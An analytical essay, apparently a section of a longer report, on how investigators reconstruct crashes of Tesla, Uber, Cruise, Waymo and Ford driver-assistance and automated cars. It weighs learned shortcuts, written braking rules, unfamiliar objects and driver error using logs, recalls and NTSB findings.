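Whether the car could have stopped in time depends on which detection one counts. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 55 metres to stop. If it had braked as soon as the Tahoe appeared in the video, it would still have hit it at about 6.5 metres per second (15 mph). Half a second's delay would have raised the impact speed to about 15 metres per second. From 107 metres, the car could have stopped with some 50 metres to spare. But a radar echo from a stationary object does not show that the system recognised a vehicle, since road signs and bridges reflect radar too. Bloom recorded the radar claim as the families' argument and did not rule on whether it was right.

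The recovered data therefore showed that the car detected the Tahoe but gave no warning. They did not by themselves explain why. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the car's emergency braking covered only objects in line with the car and in its lane. The Tahoe stood off the road, beyond the end of the lane. A company representative also testified that the 2019 system would not brake in this kind of collision at a T-junction. If so, a written rule may have stopped the car from acting on a correct detection.

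Tesla also blamed McGee's foot on the accelerator. The parties agreed that he never pressed the pedal by more than 20 percent and that Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree, but they disagreed over whether pressing it had disabled emergency braking. The accelerator is a weaker explanation for the missing collision warning, because a car may have good reason not to brake while the driver is accelerating, but that reason hardly applies to sounding an alarm.

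A learned shortcut is possible too. Vehicles parked beyond the edge of the road are nearly always harmless, because the road doesn't lead to them. A network trained on ordinary traffic could learn to treat that position as a sign that a vehicle is out of the way, which would be wrong where the road ends. This is a guess about Tesla's network, and none of the published accounts reports a test of it. The augmented video showed the car planning a path through the Tahoe, which would fit either such a shortcut or a planner that followed a written rule to ignore objects outside the lane.

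To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would want the car's estimate of where the Tahoe was relative to the car's path, and any record of why the braking software rejected the Tahoe as a target. If the estimate was right and a lane rule rejected the Tahoe, the fault lay in the design. If the network had placed the Tahoe to one side of the path, the investigator would have to find out which cue caused the error. Moore, who worked with the recovered data, never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have activated.

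### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, who had already settled with the families. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

A court can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a death without anyone finding a learned shortcut. The jury did not have to decide how the network worked. Claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial, but Bloom had already dismissed those of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). Kushner lists misleading marketing third among the arguments that persuaded the jury. Tesla summarises the design case as three complaints: McGee could use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, the system did too little to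 keep him attentive, and the emergency braking ignored objects outside the lane. The first two complaints would stand even if the car's perception had been flawless, and the third concerns what engineers designed the brakes to respond to.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it, citing tests in which none of that year's most advanced models could avoid a crash at his speed. Those tests are relevant to whether the design fell short of what was possible at the time, but they don't explain why this car detected the Tahoe and gave no warning.

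Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). On 9 July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award against Tesla. The appeal still appears to be pending.

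### Matching records from outside

Few crashes lead to a trial, and for most crashes outsiders have only public records. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal showed how much outsiders can learn by combining these records. By then Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes to NHTSA, but the public versions of its reports left out the company's descriptions of what had happened. State crash reports include an officer's description, and often a diagram, but the officer may have no reliable way to tell whether driver assistance was on.

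The reporters matched the two sets of records and pieced together 222 crashes. If a federal entry and a state report list the same car model, place and time, they probably refer to the same crash. The federal entry shows that driver assistance was in use, and the state report describes what happened. In the Journal's count, a Tesla veered suddenly in 44 of the crashes and failed to stop or yield for an obstacle in 31.

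This is useful for deciding where to look. If dozens of cars fail to stop for obstacles, an investigator can compare the scenes and look for common features, such as darkness or an unusual shape. But the categories describe what the cars did, not why they did it. The Key Largo crash would count as a failure to stop whether the cause was a written rule, a learned shortcut or the driver pressing the accelerator. The 222 crashes were also not a random sample, since the reporters could match only those with a sufficiently detailed state report available. A shortcut that seems common among them might be common only in the states with the most open records.

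### What the rules require

US law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, though nearly all new cars have one. If a manufacturer fits one, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations sets the minimum data it must record, including speed, accelerator use and brake use for the last five seconds before impact, at two samples a second. A car travelling at 33 metres per second covers more than 16 metres between samples. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which will show much more precisely when the car began to slow down. Most manufacturers must comply by September 2027. Recorders still won't have to store what a driver-assistance system detected, or even whether it was on.

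Part 563 also requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception to get them. Neither rule gives the owner a way to decode the driving computer's log, so the Key Largo families needed a hacker.

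The UN's vehicle regulations, which many countries apply but the United States does not, go somewhat further. Regulation 160 sets standards for event data recorders, and the European Union has required a recorder in all new cars since July 2024. EU law also calls for data on the state of the car's safety systems, which could help show whether emergency braking had activated. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions. It requires a separate recorder that records the software version in use and when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator who knows the version can at least ask the manufacturer for the right network. But the recorder does not store camera images or the network's detections, so it cannot supply the scene for a replay.

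The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, called for more crash data in 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida and the Tesla's driver died. It recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand how an automated control system behaved in a crash. It also recommended that NHTSA have new vehicles record those data in a readily usable form. If the format had been common to all vehicles, Riso could have read the data without going to Coral Gables.

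A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. As amended in June 2025, it covers crashes in which driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company has to report what it knows, but the order doesn't require it to attach the log or preserve the network.

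The manufacturer must give NHTSA the full report, but it may ask the agency to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Without the narrative, outsiders have to look for the circumstances in police files, as the Journal did. Those files rarely contain the software version, which outsiders need to tell whether two similar crashes involved the same trained network.

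## How do investigators rebuild what the system perceived?

To reconstruct a crash from a driving system's log, investigators put every record on a single timeline, usually counting back from the impact. They use video and physical evidence to work out where everything really was. They can then compare this with the output of each stage, from detection to planning, to find where the failure began.

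The fullest published accounts come from cases in which the developer supplied the data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and that December two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. Only the Tempe crash was fatal. All four cars had automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions.

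### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the Volvo with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Uber gave investigators its data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the events before the crash.

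The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The 74-metre distance comes from the investigators, and the others are rough estimates from the logged speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 108 metres | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
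| 5.2 seconds | 100 metres | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 seconds | 80 metres | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 seconds | 74 metres | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | 72 to 50 metres | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 seconds | 48 metres | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 seconds | 46 metres | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
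| 1.5 seconds | 27 metres | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 seconds | 22 metres | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's previously detected positions with a goal that depended on its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software generally treated a newly labelled object as stationary. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as obstacles only if they were already in the car's path.

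The woman was walking across the road from left to right. After each new label, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted until the next reading, the software predicted that she would travel up the lane beside the car. The readings appear to be a tenth of a second apart. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 14 centimetres between readings, but about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected her at both times, but the software no longer connected the two positions.

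At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds, the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as its engineers had designed it to, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It alerted the operator only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, and planned to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. She took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

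The log also shows why the car slowed from 44.8 mph to 39 mph over the last four seconds. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the log, an investigator could easily have mistaken this for a late reaction to the pedestrian, because an event data recorder would have shown the loss of speed but not the reason for it.

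Video alone would also have misled investigators. Radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact, but she first becomes visible in the forward camera recordings about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour also found that people could see considerably better there than the video suggests.

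### Which parts were learned?

The changing labels were probably the learned part of the failure. Neither of the two published technical accounts describes how the software assigned them, but trained networks were by then the usual way to do it. The software also used a priority scheme to decide which sensor's tracking to favour. If engineers wrote that scheme by hand, it may have caused some of the label changes.

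Dropping the earlier positions was a design decision, and it mattered more than the wrong labels did. An object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane is a hazard however the software classifies it. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. This car could therefore have stopped if it had begun braking by about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the lidar had been detecting the woman for three seconds, long enough to establish which way she was going.

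The role of the missing crosswalk is less clear. Uber's software gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, although it could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Since it never labelled this woman as a pedestrian, that rule can't have directly affected her predicted path. But the NTSB says the software failed to label her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, and adds that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

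Engineers might have written a rule that kept the software from using the pedestrian label outside crosswalks, or a network might have learned a shortcut from training examples in which nearly everyone on foot in the road was at a crosswalk. It isn't clear from the published documents which happened, and the bicycle could also explain the wrong label. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but that had not led the company to correct the problem.

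A combination of written rules controlled the car's emergency response. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical document from the same investigation, describes what was supposed to happen after braking had been suppressed for one second. If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber said it had introduced the suppression because the system might make violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist.

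Removing the one-second suppression alone would therefore have changed little. The last chance to stop had passed a second before the suppression began. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within its limits, so the rule against hard braking would still have applied. If that rule had also been removed, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph because braking would have built up too slowly. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have further reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph, again ignoring any delay in the brakes.

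### How far to trust the developer's playback

Investigators could check some of Uber's data independently. Volvo's own control modules recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and NTSB found that their data on the car's motion matched Uber's. But the modules didn't record labels or predicted paths, so Uber was the only source for the part of the timeline that explains the failure. The group that examined the automation consisted of one government investigator and one representative each from Uber and Volvo. The best reason to trust the labels is that they reflect badly on Uber, which had little to gain from inventing them.

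Uber's claim about its later software deserves more caution, because NTSB attributes it to Uber and does not describe any check of its own. Investigators asked what difference the company's changes would have made, and Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 version. Uber said this version correctly labelled the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact.

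Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show which change would have saved her. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer suppressed braking, and included other changes. It also labelled her correctly, so something in detection or classification must have improved. Uber would have had to change one thing at a time to separate these effects. Its engineers had also had six months to study this scene, so success on it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another pedestrian with a bicycle.

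The XC90's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo ran its own simulation of the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement, and found that the car would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car avoided her because it arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is generous because the real crash involved misperception. Even so, the results show that a slightly later arrival could have given her time to walk clear.

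### The Cruise car that started moving again

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had paused in its lane. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it pulled forward again, dragging her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

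Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, with large parts blacked out. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise, going through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, the company's own visualisation tool. They also interviewed staff and read Cruise's internal analysis of the crash. They cautioned that they could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what the company gave them.

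There was some reason for caution, because a law firm that Cruise hired found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out when they briefed regulators that day. They had meant to rely on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had been hit. When Cruise's software detected a collision, it used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact to decide whether the car had been hit at the front, the rear or one side. The pedestrian was lying so low and close that the lidars detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore didn't match her real position, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

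That choice determined what the car did next. The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it treated a side impact as less severe and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, out of the traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. The car stopped only after its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

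Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by its account, the car would apparently have stayed still if either error had been absent, so the ranking is a matter of judgment. With an accurate map, the software would still have misjudged the impact, but the mistake would have been harmless, at least on that street.

Labels mattered much less here than in Tempe. Cruise's software had also labelled the pedestrian only intermittently in the last second or so, and at the end it detected only that the space was occupied. But Cruise's engineers had written a rule that, after a collision, treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so a correct label would have produced the same response. Exponent could therefore rule out the unstable labels as a cause of the dragging, which it could not have done from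 the video.

The first impact is more contested. The car tracked the pedestrian accurately from 38 seconds before it hit her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software checked only whether either would enter the car's path. Exponent concluded that the car's collision with her "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her.

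In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in the published documents and reached a harsher verdict from the same evidence. He highlighted Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a system that reacted to that collision would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, unless it meant only that human drivers would probably have failed too, as it also argued.

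In Koopman's reading, the learned policy also contributed to the crash. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, before she reached the Nissan's, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a trained model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that California law requires a driver to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, and a car that had slowed would have been farther back when she was thrown into its lane. Because the prediction was correct, an investigator looking only for wrong outputs would have missed this problem.

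In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In the recall, as quoted by NHTSA, Cruise attributed the problem to the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and said it could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. That description matches Exponent's later finding about the side impact, but neither publicly explains why the tracking failed. A person tumbling over a car's bonnet must be very rare in training data, which could be the reason, but no test of this explanation has appeared.

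### Two Waymo cars and one pickup

The Phoenix collisions look more like the result of a learned shortcut. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared center turn lane, towing a pickup backwards. The pickup was at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

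The second collision was useful evidence. A single collision might have come from a dirty sensor or a momentary lapse in tracking. When two cars fail in the same way within minutes, the cause is much more likely to be the software they share and the scene in front of them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) places the failure in prediction. The pickup was travelling backwards, so its rearmost wheels were probably its front wheels, which steer. They were turned, which kept the pickup at a constant angle to the tow truck and off to one side. Waymo says that in this position the software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Waymo does not say in the filing that the car misjudged the pickup's angle, although people sometimes describe the failure that way. The software may have measured the angle correctly and still predicted the wrong motion.

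Training could produce this error because almost every vehicle on the road moves roughly the way it is pointing, so a network can lower its prediction error by relying heavily on orientation. If the network projected the pickup's path along a line 20 degrees from its real course, the predicted position after 20 metres would be almost 7 metres to one side, nearly two lanes away. The Waymo car would keep going because its software predicted that the lane would clear. The pickup stayed at the same angle and never drifted away, which repeatedly contradicted such a prediction, but a network that gave too much weight to orientation might not have corrected itself.

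Nobody has published a test of this explanation. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the recall form's field for the cause of the defect. The company began releasing a software update nine days after the collisions and had installed it in all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It described the remedy only as new software, so the public can't tell whether engineers retrained a network, added a rule for towed vehicles or did both.

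### When the named cause may be incomplete

A later recall is more informative, though it has also had problems. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes started moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

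Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car. The fault therefore lay in how the new prediction method interacted with the existing feature, and an engineer who tested either one separately might have found nothing wrong. The filing does not specify whether the new method was a trained network, although developers generally use one for tasks like predicting what other road users will do.

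The release date helped narrow the search because the behaviour appeared only with that version. Waymo identified the problem in October 2025 and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The update stopped the software from putting getting out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo does not mention correcting the mistaken conclusion that the car was in the way, though it refers to unspecified other improvements around school buses.

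If a diagnosis of this kind is right, the behaviour should stop once the company removes the cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over continued violations around school buses. Most of the incidents had occurred after the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency will examine the causes and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo may have identified a real cause but fixed it incompletely, or another cause may produce the same behaviour. The incidents are good evidence that the original diagnosis wasn't the whole explanation, though they don't prove it was wrong.

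After a driverless car with nobody on board entered a flooded road on 20 April, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) stated that the car had detected potentially impassable water and slowed down without stopping. Because detection had worked, the fault was in the car's response. That finding came from the car's log. A car that had missed the water and slowed for some other reason would have looked much the same to a bystander.

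On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning problem and the second a perception problem. The wording may cover several events with different causes, but an outsider can't tell from it which cause applies to which event.

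Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities and also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. All its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. Five months later, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand.

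### Where the log runs out

Uber, Cruise and Waymo had all kept intermediate outputs, such as labels, tracks and predicted paths. Without these, investigators would have known only that the Tempe car didn't brake and that two cars in Phoenix drove into a pickup. They could use the outputs to tell which stage went wrong, but mostly not why a network had produced them.

The systems' diagnostics didn't help answer that question. Uber's system reported no failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults in the Cruise car that could have contributed. These diagnostics detect problems such as a broken sensor or a crashed program, but a network that gives a wrong answer is still running normally, so it triggers no fault code.

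Investigators also had other questions to answer. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. It could support both findings without knowing why the system's labels kept changing. Exponent's deadline kept it from evaluating every relevant part of the software. Waymo left the cause field blank in all three of its 2025 and 2026 recall forms discussed here, although the defect descriptions explained part of the cause.

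A developer can often repair a system without finding the cue that caused the error. Uber's decision to keep an object's earlier positions would help with any moving object that the network labelled inconsistently, whatever the cause. But this kind of repair leaves the learned heuristic in place, and the heuristic may cause errors in another part of the software later. Neither of the published technical documents on Tempe reports replaying the scene without the bicycle, or with a crosswalk added, to find what produced the wrong labels.

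## Was it a learned shortcut, a written rule, an unfamiliar object or the driver?

Suppose a car with driver assistance hits a stopped vehicle on a dark highway at full speed, without braking. The wreck could look the same for any of four causes. The car's network may have relied on a misleading cue, a learned shortcut, and misjudged the vehicle. A written rule may have kept the car from braking even though the network detected the vehicle correctly. The vehicle may have been so unlike the training examples that the network had learned nothing useful about it. Or the driver may have overridden the system, or failed to step in when it did nothing.

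A crash can have more than one of these causes. In Tempe, unstable labels, a rule that suppressed braking and an inattentive operator all played a part. A driver-assistance system relies on a human to catch its mistakes, so when an alert driver could have avoided a collision that the system failed to prevent, both the driver and the system had to fail for it to happen. An investigator can therefore establish that the driver was at fault without learning anything about the software.

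### Ford's rule for vehicles that never moved

Two crashes in early 2024 show how a written rule can look like a failure of perception. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a stationary Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The first Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the second at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Both Ford drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, in its hands-free mode. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

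BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane and uses adaptive cruise control to manage its speed. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it. Ford told investigators that the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and that braking for no reason affects the traffic around the car. Such mistakes are more likely at long range, which is where a fast car has to start braking. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but didn't mention the rule.

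False alarms are a serious problem because real obstacles are so rare that even a low error rate can make most of the braking unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 20,000 signs, bridges and other fixed objects in a year and meets one vehicle stopped in its lane. If the software mistakes one fixed object in a thousand for a stopped vehicle, the car will brake 20 times for nothing and once for a real obstacle.

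A network could have learned the same rule. Things that have never moved are mostly part of the roadside, so ignoring them usually does no harm, and a car with such a network would behave just like the Ford in a crash at 75 mph. But Ford could tell investigators about its written rule. A written threshold should also produce an abrupt change. If engineers drove the car towards a dummy vehicle at 64 mph and again at 66, the cruise control should slow the car only in the 64 mph test, assuming the sensors detected the dummy both times. There would be no particular reason for a learned rule to change the car's behaviour at exactly 65.

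The rule can't explain why automatic emergency braking, which was switched on in both cars, never requested braking. This is a separate system without the 65 mph cutoff, and according to the manual it could respond to vehicles at any speed the car could reach. It could brake only if the combined radar and camera data gave a confidence level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The Philadelphia car stored five readings a second for the last two seconds before impact. At the start, the software was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and off to the right. The NTSB thinks this was a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the software listed no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. The forward camera's diagnostics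 showed no blockage, but it never detected a threat, so the late detection probably came from radar.

These readings make the 65 mph rule a poor explanation for the Philadelphia collision. If the cruise control had been able to brake when the software registered the Elantra, 0.4 seconds of braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken only about 6 mph off the car's speed. A slightly lower confidence threshold would not have helped either, because the confidence was 0, not 4. The main problem seems to have been that the car detected the Elantra far too late. But the module stores data only on the vehicle that the software has selected as the one ahead in its lane, so the software may have been tracking the Elantra earlier without selecting it, and a written rule could have affected that choice.

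A stopped car is a familiar object, so the camera must have missed it for some other reason. The Elantra stood between two street lights and towards the left of its lane, and the Genesis may have hidden it until late. A network that relied on lit tail lights might also have missed it if they were off. The stored images are only 120 by 160 pixels, too coarse to show whether the lamps were lit or just reflecting the Ford's headlights. If the network originally worked from much sharper images, investigators could learn little by running these through it again.

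The 65 mph rule matters more in San Antonio. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. If the Honda was already stationary when it came into range, the cruise control would not have slowed the Ford even if the sensors had detected the Honda. Nobody knows whether they did, because the module that should have stored their detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, though the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards. The rule is enough to explain why the cruise control didn't slow the car, but not why the emergency braking failed. Ford said it would not expect systems of that generation to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at highway speed.

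The San Antonio investigation also shows how easily a cue can seem to explain a crash. Police video and an examination of the bulb filaments indicated that at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. But a driver who had swerved around the Honda had earlier said its tail lights and hazard lights were off, according to a preliminary NTSB account. Unlit lights would have been a convincing explanation, because Ford warns in its manual that its car may have trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night.

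In both crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the automation. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The agency listed as contributing factors his car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's drunkenness. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was probably looking at her phone. Her speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit it also contributed.

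The NTSB did not list the Philadelphia car's failure to detect the Elantra among the causes of that crash, or the 65 mph rule among the design deficiencies it identified. The agency looked at the safety tests in use when Ford built the cars, which used stopped vehicles at speeds of no more than about 50 mph, and concluded that the failures were "not unexpected". That is a reasonable way to judge whether a product met the standards of its time, but it doesn't explain what went wrong inside the system. The agency also did not examine how well such systems can detect a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

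### An overturned trailer and a wrecked pickup

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, Steven Hendrickson was driving to work through Fontana, California, in a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on. The car hit an overturned semi-truck, and he died. The Wall Street Journal showed experts video and some of the data from the crash. One suggested that Tesla had not trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so it "just didn't know what it was". The trailer's lights were in unusual positions.

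This is an inference from how such systems tend to fail. The Journal did not report how many overturned trailers were in Tesla's training data, or what the network output as the truck came into view. Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before the impact. If so, the system responded to something, and the expert's explanation is at least incomplete. But half a second of braking at 7 metres per second squared would reduce the car's speed by only about 8 mph, so the reply means little unless we know when braking began. The 19 warnings are evidence about Hendrickson's supervision, not about what the network recognised. His widow's lawyers had asked for the car's data more than a year before the Journal's report, and Tesla said it was still gathering the data.

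It is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar object or a learned shortcut caused a failure, because unusual objects often expose shortcuts. A network that has learned to recognise lorries by a pair of low lamps under a tall rectangle will probably miss an overturned lorry because it relies on that pattern. A network that uses a broader range of features might also miss the lorry, because its training didn't determine how it should respond to one lying on its side. Engineers could test for the shortcut by showing the network upright trailers with lamps placed where they would appear on an overturned one. If it misses these too, lamp position is probably the problem. If it detects them but misses overturned trailers however they are lit, unfamiliarity is the better explanation.

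The distinction affects how to repair the network. Training on more overturned trailers would help it recognize them in either case, but if it relied on lamp position, it might still fail on a tractor or a damaged van.

The evidence is better for a similar Autopilot crash near Los Angeles, also in 2021, because an anonymous hacker gave the Journal raw data from the car. One of the Tesla's cameras registered a wrecked pickup on the road ahead, but another did not. The system still failed to recognise the pickup as the car got closer, and the car hit it at full speed. The difference between the cameras counts somewhat against the pickup being simply unfamiliar, because if the network could detect it in one camera's image, it must have learned something that applied to wrecked pickups.

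John Bernal, who used to label training images for Tesla, gave the Journal a different explanation. He said the cameras were badly calibrated, so an object that looked correctly placed in one camera could appear six feet too far ahead in another, or float five feet in the air. Software that combines the images might then reject the object because its position differs between them. But Bernal was describing clips he had labelled, not the data from this crash. The pickup's position might also have differed between images because it covered fewer pixels in one, or because of glare. Engineers could test his explanation by correcting the calibration and running the same video again, but no such test appears to have been published. If he is right, the crash had a cause outside all four explanations, since badly calibrated cameras can cause even a well-trained network to make mistakes.

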